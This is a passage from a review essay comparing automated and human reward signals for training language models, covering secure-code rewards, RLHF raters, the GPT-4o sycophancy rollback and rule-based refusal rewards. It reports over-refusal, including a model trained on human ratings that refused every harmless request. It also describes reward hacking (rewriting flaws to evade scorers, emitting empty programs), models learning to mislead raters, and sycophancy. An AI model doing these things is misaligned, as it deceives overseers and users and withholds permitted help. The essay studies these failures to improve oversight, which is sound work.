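CodeQL's errors are also systematic. Peng and colleagues give the example of a website that should redirect users only to its own domain. An insecure program might check only whether the address contains `example.com`, which `example.com.attacker.net` also does. A CodeQL rule looks for this mistake by searching for particular string operations. It caught two insecure programs, missed two others that differed only slightly, and flagged a secure one. Training would reward a model more for the versions that the rule misses, so the model could learn to write the same flaw in another form.

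The 97.54% measures only how well FALCON's fixed rules recognize a successful attack, because Le and colleagues used CWEval's own attack inputs for this test. CodeQL, by comparison, had to find the flaw from the source code alone. In normal use, FALCON also depends on its attacker to find the right input, so it will miss more than 2.62% of flaws.

Static analysis can also do much better than it did here. *Peer Pressure* (2026) compares static analysis verdicts with the results of real attacks on 600 code changes, and the two agreed on 91%. Static analysis flagged 35 changes that the attacks could not exploit and missed 19 that they could. That experiment rewarded one model for hiding flaws from a group of defending models, so undeserved rewards would have come from false positives rather than, as is usual, from missed flaws.

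### Reinforcement learning with different security rewards

Le and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-Coder, an open coding model, in versions with three and seven billion parameters. Each program earned a reward of

$$\frac{r_{\text{func}} + r_{\text{sec}}}{2},$$

where $r_{\text{func}}$ is the share of ordinary tests passed and $r_{\text{sec}}$ is the security reward. With FALCON, $r_{\text{sec}}$ was 0 if a fixed rule found a violation and 1 otherwise.

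One alternative was a static analyzer that Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) had built for *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* after finding CodeQL ineffective on their tasks. It traces data from user input to dangerous operations, such as database queries, and flags a program if the input isn't made safe along the way. The other was a learned scorer that Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2026) had trained for *SecCodePRM* to rate code step by step. Its training labels came from static analyzers and human experts. If a vulnerable function was later fixed, the steps that the fix changed were labeled vulnerable.

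Le and colleagues trained on 655 tasks and held out another 164 for scoring. The score was again the share of programs that passed both ordinary tests and attack tests. They repeated each run with three random seeds.

| Security reward | Held-out score, 3B model | Held-out score, 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Learned scorer | 29.46% | 54.50% |
| Static analysis | 38.75% | 57.13% |
| Static analysis and learned scorer | 38.01% | 56.89% |
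| FALCON | 49.27% | 68.70% |
| FALCON and static analysis | 57.25% | 70.87% |
| FALCON and learned scorer | 51.95% | 77.26% |

Every model's training reward rose steadily. When the 3B model was trained with static analysis alone or the learned scorer alone, its held-out score eventually fell while its training reward kept rising. Le and colleagues call this pattern consistent with reward overoptimization, in which a model keeps raising an imperfect score after higher scores have stopped reflecting progress toward the goal.

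The reward formula shows how this can happen. A program that passes every test but has a flaw the scorer recognizes earns 0.5. The model can raise this to 1.0 by removing the flaw or by rewriting it in a form the scorer misses. It can also earn 0.9 by deleting the risky part, as long as 80% of the tests still pass. Rewriting the flaw and deleting the risky part both produce programs that fail the held-out measure. Early in training, real repairs may be the easiest way to earn more. Once the model has made the repairs it can, further gains increasingly come from the scorer's mistakes.

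When Yao and colleagues rewarded a model only for avoiding vulnerabilities in early experiments, it learned to write empty programs or nothing but comments, which contain no vulnerabilities. In a later run with the same kind of reward, 92.68% of the programs written by a half-billion-parameter model passed the analyzer, but only 7.32% passed the ordinary tests.

FALCON's security reward has the same loophole. The reward is 1 whenever no fixed rule finds a violation, even if no probe managed to attack the program, so an empty program could also earn it. Le and colleagues accepted this to avoid penalizing correct code. The ordinary tests therefore have to catch such programs, but those tests can be weak. In *Auditing Reward Hackability*, Claude Sonnet 4 found a wrong solution that passed the tests for 22.4% of 49 programming tasks. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 found one for 57.8%.

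The FALCON runs also reused the same probes for 50 passes through the data. An eight-billion-parameter model wrote them after reading the untrained model's solutions. A model trained this way could learn to withstand only those probes, a risk that Le and colleagues acknowledge, but the held-out scores suggest that this one learned more.

Combining signals helped only when FALCON was one of them. Le and colleagues suggest that evidence from running the code limits overoptimization while the other signal still adds useful guidance. The learned scorer may also help by ranking the eight programs written for a prompt when FALCON flags none of them and so gives them all the same reward. Static analysis and the learned scorer may add little to each other because some of the scorer's labels came from static analyzers, so both could miss the same flaws. The experiment did not test these explanations.

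### When a detector grades its own training

In their own paper, Yao and colleagues reported better results for the static-analysis reward than Le and colleagues did. After training on the same set of tasks, 60.37% of the 3B model's programs and 61.59% of the 7B model's were both functional and secure, compared with 38.75% and 57.13% in Le and colleagues' study. The main difference is probably the grader, since Yao and colleagues judged security with the same analyzer that had supplied the reward, while Le and colleagues used attack tests. The two groups also used different reinforcement learning algorithms, so the gap is not an exact measure of the grader's effect.

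The choice of grader also affects another of Yao and colleagues' conclusions. They found that a 3B model trained on the analyzer's verdicts scored 60.37%, compared with 24.39% for one trained on the results of security tests. But the analyzer also decided which programs counted as secure, so the comparison favored the model trained on its verdicts.

FALCON may have a similar but milder advantage, because both it and the benchmarks test programs by running attacks and checking the results. If a flaw needs an unusual input that neither tries, the program counts as secure in both, and a static analyzer that warned about the flaw gets no credit. The advantage is milder because the benchmarks' attacks are separate from FALCON's probes and were not available to any signal.

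### Other learned rewards, and a reward that never varied

In *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2026) argue against using static analyzers as rewards because the analyzers cover a fixed set of flaws, run slowly, and often need a complete program that compiles. They instead trained an eight-billion-parameter model on code labeled vulnerable or secure. The model receives a program and the type of flaw to look for, writes out its reasoning, and gives a verdict. Across four sets of labeled code, it caught 81% of the vulnerable examples on average, but only 59% of its warnings were correct.

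The 24,000 training prompts had no tests, so the original model's answer served as a stand-in for correct behavior. A program gained one point if its length was between 70% and 150% of that answer's, and lost two points if it was less than half as long. A program that looked secure also earned credit for having a similar structure to the answer. These terms discourage empty programs, but a program with the right length and structure can still do the wrong thing.

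Wu and colleagues report a relative improvement of about 10% in a score that gives a secure program credit for the share of functional requirements it meets. For their 7B model, the average over two benchmarks rose from 32.45% to 35.82%. The score rose by 5.3 points on CyberSecEval, which checks security with static rules and function with a language model, and by 1.4 points on CWEval, which runs the programs. An older 7B model gained 4.9 points on CyberSecEval and lost 0.9 on CWEval. But a 3B model gained slightly more on CWEval than on CyberSecEval, so the improvement doesn't always shrink when the benchmark runs the code.

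Another learned signal did better on CWEval. In *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* (Quan, Li and colleagues, 2026), a teacher model marked the tokens that made a program secure, and the model under training received extra reward for those tokens. This reward and earlier training on examples together raised a 7B model's combined function and security score from 28.9% to 38.5% on C and C++ tasks, and from 45.0% to 54.2% on Python tasks. Training on examples alone had raised the scores to 32.7% and 47.8%. Learned signals can therefore improve results on attack tests not used in training, even though the one in Le and colleagues' comparison did poorly by itself.

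The tasks matter as much as the signal. *SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026) gave function a weight of 0.6 and a clean result from Bandit, a static analyzer for Python, a weight of 0.4. In a pilot test with 20 prompts, Bandit found no problems in any of the four models' programs, including those from the model trained only to imitate examples, so every program got the same security score.

The prompts were competition puzzles, which rarely involve passwords, databases or files. Sijwali and Saha had earlier tested three existing models on such puzzles and found between 96.3% and 99.7% of the programs clean. The model with the cleanest code solved only 1.3% of the problems.

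### Whole projects and hand-built detectors

CWEval's tasks are small, with reference solutions of about ten lines, and its tests are imperfect. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) made three minor fixes to the tests before using them, and it calls programs that pass the ordinary tests "functionally plausible" rather than correct.

FALCON helped much less on SusVibes, a set of 186 tasks in real Python projects where the reference solutions average 172 lines. Across four coding models, it raised the share of solutions that met the benchmark's security criterion by 3.2 to 5.0 percentage points. GPT-5.4 went from 20.25% to 25.27%, so about three quarters of its solutions still failed that criterion. Before FALCON, one agent built on GPT-5.4 met the functional criterion on 93.01% of tasks but the security criterion on only 28.49%, so a developer who relied on the functional tests would have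 accepted many insecure solutions.

SusVibes covers 77 CWE entries, while FALCON's 21 detectors cover 33. Le and colleagues wrote each detector by hand from the CWE catalog's description, without consulting benchmark tests or results, and had to decide which observable event counts as each kind of flaw. Some detectors need more information than the catalog provides. One compares the length of an encryption key with the minimum in the task description, and another checks whether a user without permission gained access to protected data. If the task description doesn't specify the minimum or who has permission, these detectors have nothing to compare with the trace, so an insecure program can pass, as it can with a weak contract.

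These experiments show that some automated signals are much better than others. They don't show that any of them is better than preference labels from security reviewers, because none of the experiments trained a model on people's choices between two programs. The closest thing to such reviewers was the group of human experts who helped label data for the learned scorer, but they marked flaws in existing code rather than comparing a model's answers.

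## Human ratings of answers that raters cannot check

The secure-code experiments had no human raters, so they can't show whether people would have caught the flaws that some automated signals missed. The case for verification assumes that people would often miss them, particularly in long or technical answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a model for human approval makes its mistakes even harder for people to notice. They used small open models of that period, and a later review found serious faults in their setup, so the study is now more useful for the mechanism it describes than for its numbers.

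### More approval without more correct answers

The reading task came from QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. Llama-2-7B chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. In the programming task, a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrote Python solutions to exercises from APPS, which is also the source of Tan's Dafny tasks. The researchers had an answer key for the reading questions and an average of 34 tests per programming exercise, so they could compare raters' approval with correctness.

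The researchers hired 35 people through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, to judge answers to the reading questions, and ten students with Python experience to judge the programs. The freelancers had the passage and three minutes per answer. The students had ten minutes per program and could write tests and run it. Everyone earned more for correct judgments, and the researchers had dismissed people who did poor or careless work in a trial round.

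For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained one reward model on people's ratings of similar arguments and another on general preference labels from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded each program for passing the exercise's two easiest tests. These were meant to imitate the tests that raters wrote in a pilot study, which were simple and averaged about 2.4 per program.

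| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved, before and after | Mistaken ratings, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general preference labels | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Actual correctness hardly changed in any of the three. The researchers counted approvals of wrong answers only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the rise. The students didn't put in less effort either, since they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

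After training, the arguments for wrong answers were self-contradictory less often, and their invented evidence was more believable. The faulty programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the students relied on a few tests they wrote themselves, and the programs often passed them. One such program passed every test the student wrote but only 26.8% of the exercise's own tests. The untrained model's program for the same exercise passed 58.3%, but its clear layout made the error easy to find.

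The programming run used no human labels. It used two easy tests, which are a weak automatic check, so the result is as much a warning about weak test suites as about raters. It also shows that a model trained to pass weak tests becomes better at getting its programs accepted by people whose own tests are weak.

### Missing stories

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that it cut off most of each story before the model received it. GPT-4o estimated that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward model received none of the story. A model trained under these conditions can't learn to answer correctly, so it can increase its reward only by making its answers more convincing.

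They then repeated the training with general preference labels. This time they gave the full story to both the language model and the reward model, replaced Llama-2 with the newer Llama-3.1-8B, and prompted for reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In the original study, it had stayed near 50%, no better than guessing between two options.

Chandna and colleagues attribute the original model's gaming of the reward entirely to the missing text, but their control run contradicts this. When they cut the stories again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the newer model or the new prompts must also have made a difference. They didn't repeat the human study. The retrained model still got 28% of its answers wrong, and raters might find those wrong answers more convincing than the earlier ones.

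In a reply published with the critique, Wen and colleagues argue that real raters have no time to check long articles, so a reward model without the article is a realistic substitute for them. But the raters in their study had the passage, though only for three minutes, so the reward model had less information than the people it replaced. The reading results are therefore weak evidence of what ordinary training does.

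The programming result has held up better, although it is based on only ten students. The software cut off about 30% of the exercise descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

### Why missed errors earn reward

Suppose a model writes 100 programs, of which 40 are correct and 60 are faulty. A rater approves all the correct programs and 18 of the faulty ones. Those 18 fail only on very large inputs, which the rater never tries, while the other 42 fail on ordinary inputs. Each approved program gets a reward of 1 and each rejected program gets 0. The approved programs' reward is above the average of 0.58, so training makes all 58 of them more likely by the same factor, including the 18 faulty ones.

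DPO is derived from the weighting $e^{r/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.5$, this weighting raises the probability of approved programs relative to rejected ones by a factor of about 7.4. The table compares this rater with one who also approves 30% of faulty programs but misses faults at random.

| | Before training | After, same fault always missed | After, faults missed at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct programs | 40% | 63% | 73% |
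| Faulty programs | 60% | 37% | 27% |
| Share of faulty programs approved | 30% | 76% | 30% |

In the middle column, the share of programs that fail on large inputs has risen from 18% to 28%, and the share that fail on ordinary inputs has fallen from 42% to 9%. The model has improved, but the rater now approves three quarters of its faulty programs, though the rater is as careful as before. When misses are random, every faulty program has the same expected reward of 0.3, so no kind of fault becomes more common relative to the others. Gupta and Joshi found the same difference between random and learnable errors in automatic checkers.

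The outcome is worse on harder tasks. Suppose only five of the 100 programs were correct at the start, and the rater again always missed the same fault in 30% of the faulty ones. After training, programs with that fault would make up two thirds of the output.

Preference labels also miss errors that the rater cannot detect. A rater who notices failures on ordinary inputs but not on large ones will prefer a program that fails only on large inputs to one that fails on ordinary inputs. But this rater will see no difference in function between the preferred program and a correct one, and may choose whichever has the tidier layout.

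Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia prove a general version of this in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026). When optimization is weak, a behavior becomes more common if outputs that show it earn a higher average reward than outputs that don't. In the example, programs with the hidden fault earn an average reward of 1 and the others average 0.49, so the hidden fault becomes more common. Correct programs also average more than faulty ones, so they become more common too. Training would reduce correctness only if wrong answers earned a higher average reward than right ones.

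A wrong answer can be rated above a correct one when it is what the user wants to hear. Shapira and colleagues use "sycophancy" to mean agreement with a user's false belief. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, had a model write 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored the replies with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the replies that agreed scored higher on average.

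The researchers had told the model which kind of reply to write, so these percentages describe the reward models, not how often a chatbot would agree. They then let a model answer freely and picked the highest-scoring of several answers. When they picked from more answers, agreement became more common on the prompts where the reward models favored it and less common on the rest. This confirms that optimization amplifies a bias in the reward, but the experiment did not measure whether people noticed the errors.

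### Users' reactions and the GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models in ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on April 28.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an early assessment of why an update made the model more sycophantic. The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In some cases, the model's memory of earlier conversations made the problem worse.

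Someone who clicks thumbs-up in ChatGPT is rating an answer about their own question, belief or problem, usually without instructions or a second answer to compare. A paid rater typically compares two answers to someone else's prompt and can follow written guidelines. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that models become more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because someone with a false belief will tend to prefer the answer that agrees with it.

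The rollback is therefore evidence against relying on users' reactions, but it provides little evidence about paid preference labels. OpenAI does not explain what the main reward signal consisted of. If it included paid labels, they had helped restrain the model before the update.

### Problems that no test covered

Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations of the new version looked good, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. None of the evaluations used to decide on the release measured sycophancy, although the company's written guidelines for its models discourage it. The company's expert testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but some were concerned about the change in the model's tone and style, and some said its behavior felt "slightly off". OpenAI released the update anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

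A verifier checks only the properties in its specification, so it could not have detected what the testers objected to. Their objection was vague, though, and OpenAI had to weigh it against favorable numbers. Although a remark like this can't be used to label thousands of outputs, it can prompt someone to write the missing test. After the rollback, OpenAI began adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process.

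People also catch some errors that models miss. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions. They chose tasks that are difficult for models, including spotting deception by a model, recognizing unsafe plans and checking facts. Groups of three raters were right on 62.5% of the questions, and Anthropic's Sonnet was right on 65.3%. On 12.7% of the questions, the raters were right and Sonnet was wrong.

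Without help, the groups also judged 89.7% of detailed unsafe plans correctly, which suggests that people can recognize many dangerous plans. Some of that score may come from a tendency to call plans unsafe, since a rater who called every plan unsafe would score 100% on these plans but misjudge every safe one.

### Help from models, time and training

Shi and colleagues tried two ways of helping raters. In one, Sonnet gave up to three candidate answers in random order, each with a short reason. In the other, Google's Gemini split the question into parts, filled in the ones it was confident about and left the rest to the rater.

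| Help | Right overall | Right where the model was wrong | Change where the model was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers from Sonnet | 62.5% → 61.7% | 36.7% → 20.6% | +7.3 points |
| Parts of the question from Gemini | 62.5% → 64.5% | 36.2% → 21.8% | +11.5 points |

The overall scores hardly changed, but the raters corrected far fewer of the model's errors. On the detailed unsafe plans, their accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with Sonnet's help and to 84.9% with Gemini's, while it rose on safe plans. Shi and colleagues' comparison of the groups could not establish cause, so differences between the raters may explain part of these changes.

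Help raised accuracy on some tasks, and on a test about bias and fairness both kinds raised it by more than 30 points. But preference labels matter most when the model being trained is wrong. If a similar model advises the rater, the rater is more likely to repeat the error, and the training data will record that error as a human judgment.

An earlier experiment, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), supports the same conclusion. On 122 questions where the model was unsure, showing raters two suggested answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points when the model was right. When the model was wrong, their accuracy did not rise significantly, and 61% of raters adopted its suggestion.

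Showing raters evidence without a verdict looks more promising. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a study of fact-checking, Shi and colleagues report that raters relied on help more appropriately when they saw search results and evidence but not the model's conclusion. A counterexample from a model checker might help raters in the same way.

Groups of three to five people with no time limit produced QuALITY's answer key, which Wen and colleagues treated as the truth, so people with enough time can produce the reference answers for that task. Wen and colleagues also call such panels too expensive for large-scale training. In Shi and colleagues' data, however, raters who took much longer were not consistently more accurate.

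Training and tools did not prevent the errors in the programming experiment either. The students had practiced on ten programs and passed a screening, and they could run code, but they still approved nearly half of the trained model's faulty programs. The experiment had no group of students who skipped the practice, so it can't show how much the practice helped.

### Which errors a verifier would remove

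Wen and colleagues also ran a version that came close to replacing the rater with a verifier. It rewarded reading answers only if they matched the key, and programs only if they passed all the exercise's tests. Correctness rose, and approval of wrong answers increased much less than with the original rewards. A program verifier with an adequate contract would also reject programs that fail only on inputs the tests leave out. In the example above, a contract that covered large inputs would remove the hidden fault's advantage, and correct programs would make up 83% of the output instead of 63%.

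Neither tests nor a contract would necessarily make the programs readable. A tangled program that meets its contract gets the same reward as a clear one, even though people may later have to change the program or notice that the contract left something out.

The reading task has no formal specification of a fair argument, but software can check whether an argument's quotations are accurate. In the debate experiments that inspired the study, a tool marked every quotation that matched the story word for word. This exposes invented quotations, but a model can still quote selectively or draw a false conclusion from accurate quotations. Rewarding only the final answer doesn't solve this either. The version trained on the answer key still produced unconvincing arguments, and readers more often said they were unsure.

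A model checker reliably finds errors like the right-turn error in the driving experiment, but no one tested whether people would miss that error. A rater would still have to object if a rule did not cover a pedestrian on the left.

Software can detect some sycophancy. If a user claims that a false answer to a factual question is right, software can compare the reply with an answer key. Shapira and colleagues argue that if such a check still rewarded agreement with the false answer, the specification would be at fault, whereas a reward model with the same bias may be reproducing what raters prefer. They propose penalizing agreement with false beliefs, but this requires a detector that can tell neutrality from soft endorsement, and a model may learn during training to exploit the detector's mistakes. The GPT-4o update also encouraged anger and impulsive decisions, often in conversations with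 no answer key. A person has to judge whether a reply comforts someone or makes their situation worse, and the user's thumbs-up may be a poor guide.

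## Refusals trained on written rules and on human ratings

None of the experiments on driving, robots and code compared automated feedback with human safety ratings, but OpenAI did so for chatbot refusals. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) trained one model on written rules about answering unsafe requests and another on ratings from people who knew the same policy. The rules are explicit but have no exact semantics, because a language model judges whether each answer follows them. The study therefore tests written requirements as feedback, without formal proof. OpenAI reports in *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* that it has used the method since it launched GPT-4.

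### From a policy to propositions

The policy has two parts. A content policy sorts requests into categories within four areas: erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. A behavior policy gives each category a response type. A request for malware should get a hard refusal, which is a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. Someone who writes about wanting to die should get a soft refusal, which acknowledges their feelings and gently encourages them to seek help but gives no suicide methods. The model should comply with everything else, including requests close to the boundary, such as classifying a hateful text or summarizing a historical crime.

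Mu and colleagues noticed that language models answer narrow questions, such as whether a reply contains an apology, more accurately than they rate a reply against a long policy. They therefore split the policy into 21 propositions, such as "refuses" (the reply states an inability to comply) and "judgmental" (the reply criticizes the user's request or values). For each proposition, a language model called the grader reads the conversation and a description of the policy, then answers yes or no. The probabilities it gives to "yes" and "no" are used to estimate how likely the proposition is to be true.

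Rules use the propositions to sort replies into five classes: ideal, acceptable with style flaws, unacceptable, illogical, and containing disallowed content. An ideal hard refusal must contain the apology and the statement of inability, and nothing else. A judgmental one is unacceptable. Software multiplies the probabilities of the relevant propositions to estimate how likely a reply is to belong to each class. For hard refusals, this gives 20 numbers per reply, one for each of the 15 propositions and five classes.

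### Fitting the score to a ranking

The total reward for a reply $c$ to a prompt $p$ is

$$R_{\text{tot}}(p,c) = R_{\text{rm}}(p,c) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\phi_i(p,c).$$

$R_{\text{rm}}$ comes from an ordinary reward model, trained on people's preference labels for helpfulness alone. Each $\phi_i$ is one of the grader's numbers, and $w_i$ is its weight. To find the weights, Mu and colleagues had a language model write four replies to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a prompt that calls for a hard refusal, these were an ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and a reply with disallowed content. The rules determine the order, so no one had to compare the replies. The weights then minimize a hinge loss over pairs in which $c_a$ should rank above $c_b$:

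$$L(w) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(p,c_a,c_b)\in D} \max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{tot}}(p,c_b) - R_{\text{tot}}(p,c_a)\big).$$

A pair adds nothing to the loss once the better reply leads by at least one point. Here is a simplified example with three propositions and invented numbers, for a user who asks how to build a bomb:

| Reply | Refuses | Judgmental | Disallowed content | Reward model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
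| Brief apology and refusal | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Refusal that scolds the user | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.8 | −0.1 |
| Instructions | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 2.0 | −1.6 |

The reward model ranks the replies in exactly the wrong order because it has learned only what users find helpful. With all the weights at zero, the three pairs have losses of 1.3, 2.5 and 2.2, an average of 2.0. Weights of +1 for "refuses", −2 for "judgmental" and −4 for "disallowed content" produce the totals in the last column. Each reply now scores more than a point higher than the next-best one, so the loss is zero.

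Fitting so few weights takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. But the total is the sum of the two scores, so a large enough helpfulness score can still outweigh the rules. If the reward model had given the instructions 6.0, their total would have been 2.4, twice that of the ideal refusal. Mu and colleagues therefore checked how often a flawed reply outscored the ideal one before they trained the chatbot. With their largest grader, this happened in 0.28% of comparisons for hard refusals and 1.52% of comparisons for requests the model should answer. With the smallest grader, the rate for requests the model should answer was 32.67%.

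### What the evaluators found

For the comparison model, annotators with several months of experience labeling similar prompts rated four replies to each safety prompt from 1 to 7. Their instructions, based on the same policy, were to give a perfect refusal a 7, a wordy refusal a lower score, and disallowed content a 1. These ratings were converted into comparisons for the reward model. A third model, the baseline, was trained only on helpfulness data.

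Researchers on the team then judged the three models' replies in random order, without knowing which model had written each one. They classed 283 prompts as harmless and 70 as requiring a hard refusal. Some prompts were real user messages that a moderation model had flagged as unsafe. Another 198 came from XSTest, a set of harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

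| Training | Not unsafe | Not over-refusing | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.64% | 98.13% | 95.8 |
| Human safety ratings | 100% | 84.70% | 91.7 |
| Written rules | 97.27% | 97.01% | 97.1 |

"Not unsafe" is the share of replies without disallowed content, and "not over-refusing" is the share of harmless requests that the model did not refuse. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, $2ab/(a+b)$, which is high only if both are high.

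The model trained on human ratings produced nothing unsafe but refused about 15% of harmless requests. Asked for the perfect strategy for stealing a base in baseball, it apologized and said it couldn't assist. On XSTest, an automated count found that it made this kind of mistake on only 4.5% of the questions. If the evaluators saw a similar rate there, it must have refused about 40% of the other 85 harmless prompts, which were real messages that the moderation model had wrongly flagged. In that case, borderline requests would be a bigger problem for the model than alarming words.

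The difference in safety is less certain than the difference in refusals. A gap of 2.73 points is at most about ten of 353 replies. If only the 70 prompts that required a refusal could elicit disallowed content, a model that passed all 70 might still fail on about 4% of such prompts if tested on many more.

However, an automated test on 790 unsafe messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, produced the same order. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, flagged 1.2% of replies from the model trained on human ratings, 4.8% from the one trained on rules and 14.3% from the baseline. Compared with the baseline, training on rules reduced flagged replies by about two thirds, and training on human ratings reduced them by over 90%.

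### Which error costs more

The rules win on the F1 score, but that score treats the two kinds of error almost symmetrically, and few people would weigh a refused baseball question as heavily as a working bomb recipe. Suppose that one unsafe answer does as much harm as $k$ needless refusals, that half of all requests are dangerous, and that the evaluators' rates apply to the dangerous and the harmless half respectively. Each model's cost per 100 requests of each type is then:

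- helpfulness only: $6.36k + 1.87$
- human safety ratings: $15.30$
- written rules: $2.73k + 2.99$

The model trained on written rules is the best choice when $k$ is between about 0.3 and 4.5. Above 4.5, the model trained on human ratings is best, and below 0.3, the baseline is.

Few services receive equal numbers of dangerous and harmless requests, and the mix greatly affects the comparison. If one request in 100 is dangerous, 10,000 requests lead to about three unsafe answers and 296 needless refusals with the rules, compared with none and 1,515 with the human ratings. One unsafe answer would then have to be as bad as about 450 needless refusals for the human ratings to be the better choice. It might well be that bad if it gave instructions that could kill many people, but surely not if it were a crude joke, which is a reason to choose the balance between unsafe answers and needless refusals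 separately for each category of harm.

A developer can also shift this balance. In tests on a smaller model, Mu and colleagues set the rule weights by hand instead of fitting them. With large weights, the model was about as safe as the one trained on human ratings and refused far fewer harmless requests. Rules and ratings can also be combined. Adding the fitted rules to the reward model that had learned from human safety ratings cut needless refusals by 16 percentage points and lowered safety by about three points.

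### Why the human ratings did badly at first

The human ratings in the table are from a second attempt. After the first training run, the model refused every harmless request in the evaluation set. It also got a perfect safety score, because a model that refuses everything never gives a harmful answer.

The safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's training data, but it was enough to make the model score needless refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. The annotators had rarely rated refusals of harmless requests, though they had not rated them too highly when they did. Their instructions asked for diverse replies but didn't say how often these should include a refusal, and only a third of the harmless prompts had one ranked low. Across the safety data, good refusals outnumbered bad ones by three to one.

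To repair the data, the researchers replaced one of the weaker replies to each harmless prompt with a refusal from a handmade list of about 50. The rule-based score avoids the problem because it applies during reinforcement learning. When the model refuses a harmless request, the grader detects the refusal and the reward drops, even if no one included such an example beforehand.

The two models differed in more than who judged their replies. Human ratings went through a reward model, while the grader's scores entered the reward directly, and the models also learned from different example answers at the start. The remaining over-refusal could come from the raters, the mix of examples or the reward model, and the results can't separate these causes. One could test this by training a reward model on rankings produced by the rules. If a model trained with it also over-refused, the raters' judgment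 would not be the cause.

Another weakness of the internal automated scores is that the same grader and propositions both supplied the reward and measured the result, much as a static analyzer did in some of the secure-code studies. Mu and colleagues used new prompts and left out the fitted weights, but they acknowledge that correlated errors may remain.

There is little sign that this overlap favored the rule-trained model. By the grader's own propositions, 4.0% of the rule-trained model's replies to the WildChat messages were unsafe, compared with 0.2% for the model trained on human ratings. That gap is wider than the one Llama Guard found. The human evaluation avoids the overlap, but its judges were team members who knew the policy extremely well, so they could tell whether a reply followed the policy but were poorly placed to notice where the policy itself was wrong.

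### The people behind the rules

Mu and colleagues labeled 518 replies by hand, proposition by proposition, and rewrote the grader's prompts until its answers agreed with theirs. The largest grader was right 93.63% of the time on these replies and the smallest 43.78%. These figures may be too high, because the researchers had tuned the prompts on the same replies. Accuracy also varied with the proposition. The largest grader was right 99.2% of the time about insults, but only 82.9% of the time about whether a reply was complete and accurate.

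The researchers also tested the human-ratings method with only 518 labeled replies, the same number the rules method used. A medium-sized model trained this way scored 81.5 on F1, compared with 85.7 using all the human ratings and 94.1 using the rules. The comparison is rough because different people labeled the two sets, but it suggests that a few hundred labels are more useful for calibrating a grader than for training a reward model.

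The figure of 518 leaves out much of the human work, however. People debated and wrote both parts of the policy before the study began. People also supplied the preference labels behind $R_{\text{rm}}$, sorted 1,338 evaluation prompts by category and judged the final replies. During training, a moderation model and other software decided which type of response each prompt should get. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that developers build such moderation classifiers from thousands of human-curated examples. Human labelers agreed with the software on 85% of the training prompts it marked as safe to answer. For the other 15%, the rules may have pushed the model toward a response that a person reading the same policy would have rejected.

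The annotators also made mistakes that a rule could correct. In one experiment, when messages were about self-harm, some of them favored replies that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped users in other regions. A preference label doesn't record why an annotator chose a reply, so developers might discover the problem only after training and then have to collect new labels. With rules, they can change one line and rescore everything.

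However, the rule is that an ideal soft refusal provides no resources at all, so it removes the misplaced US number but would also penalize the correct local number for a user who has said where they live. A better proposition would be that the number works in the user's country, but the grader would often lack the information to check this. Clinicians might also disagree about whether a person in danger is better off with an imperfect number or none, but the grader applies the rule consistently regardless of which view is right.

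OpenAI warns that moving safety checks from people to models can reduce human oversight and amplify the models' biases. It suggests combining rules with human feedback and says the rules are hard to apply to subjective tasks such as judging an essay.

### From refusing requests to limiting answers

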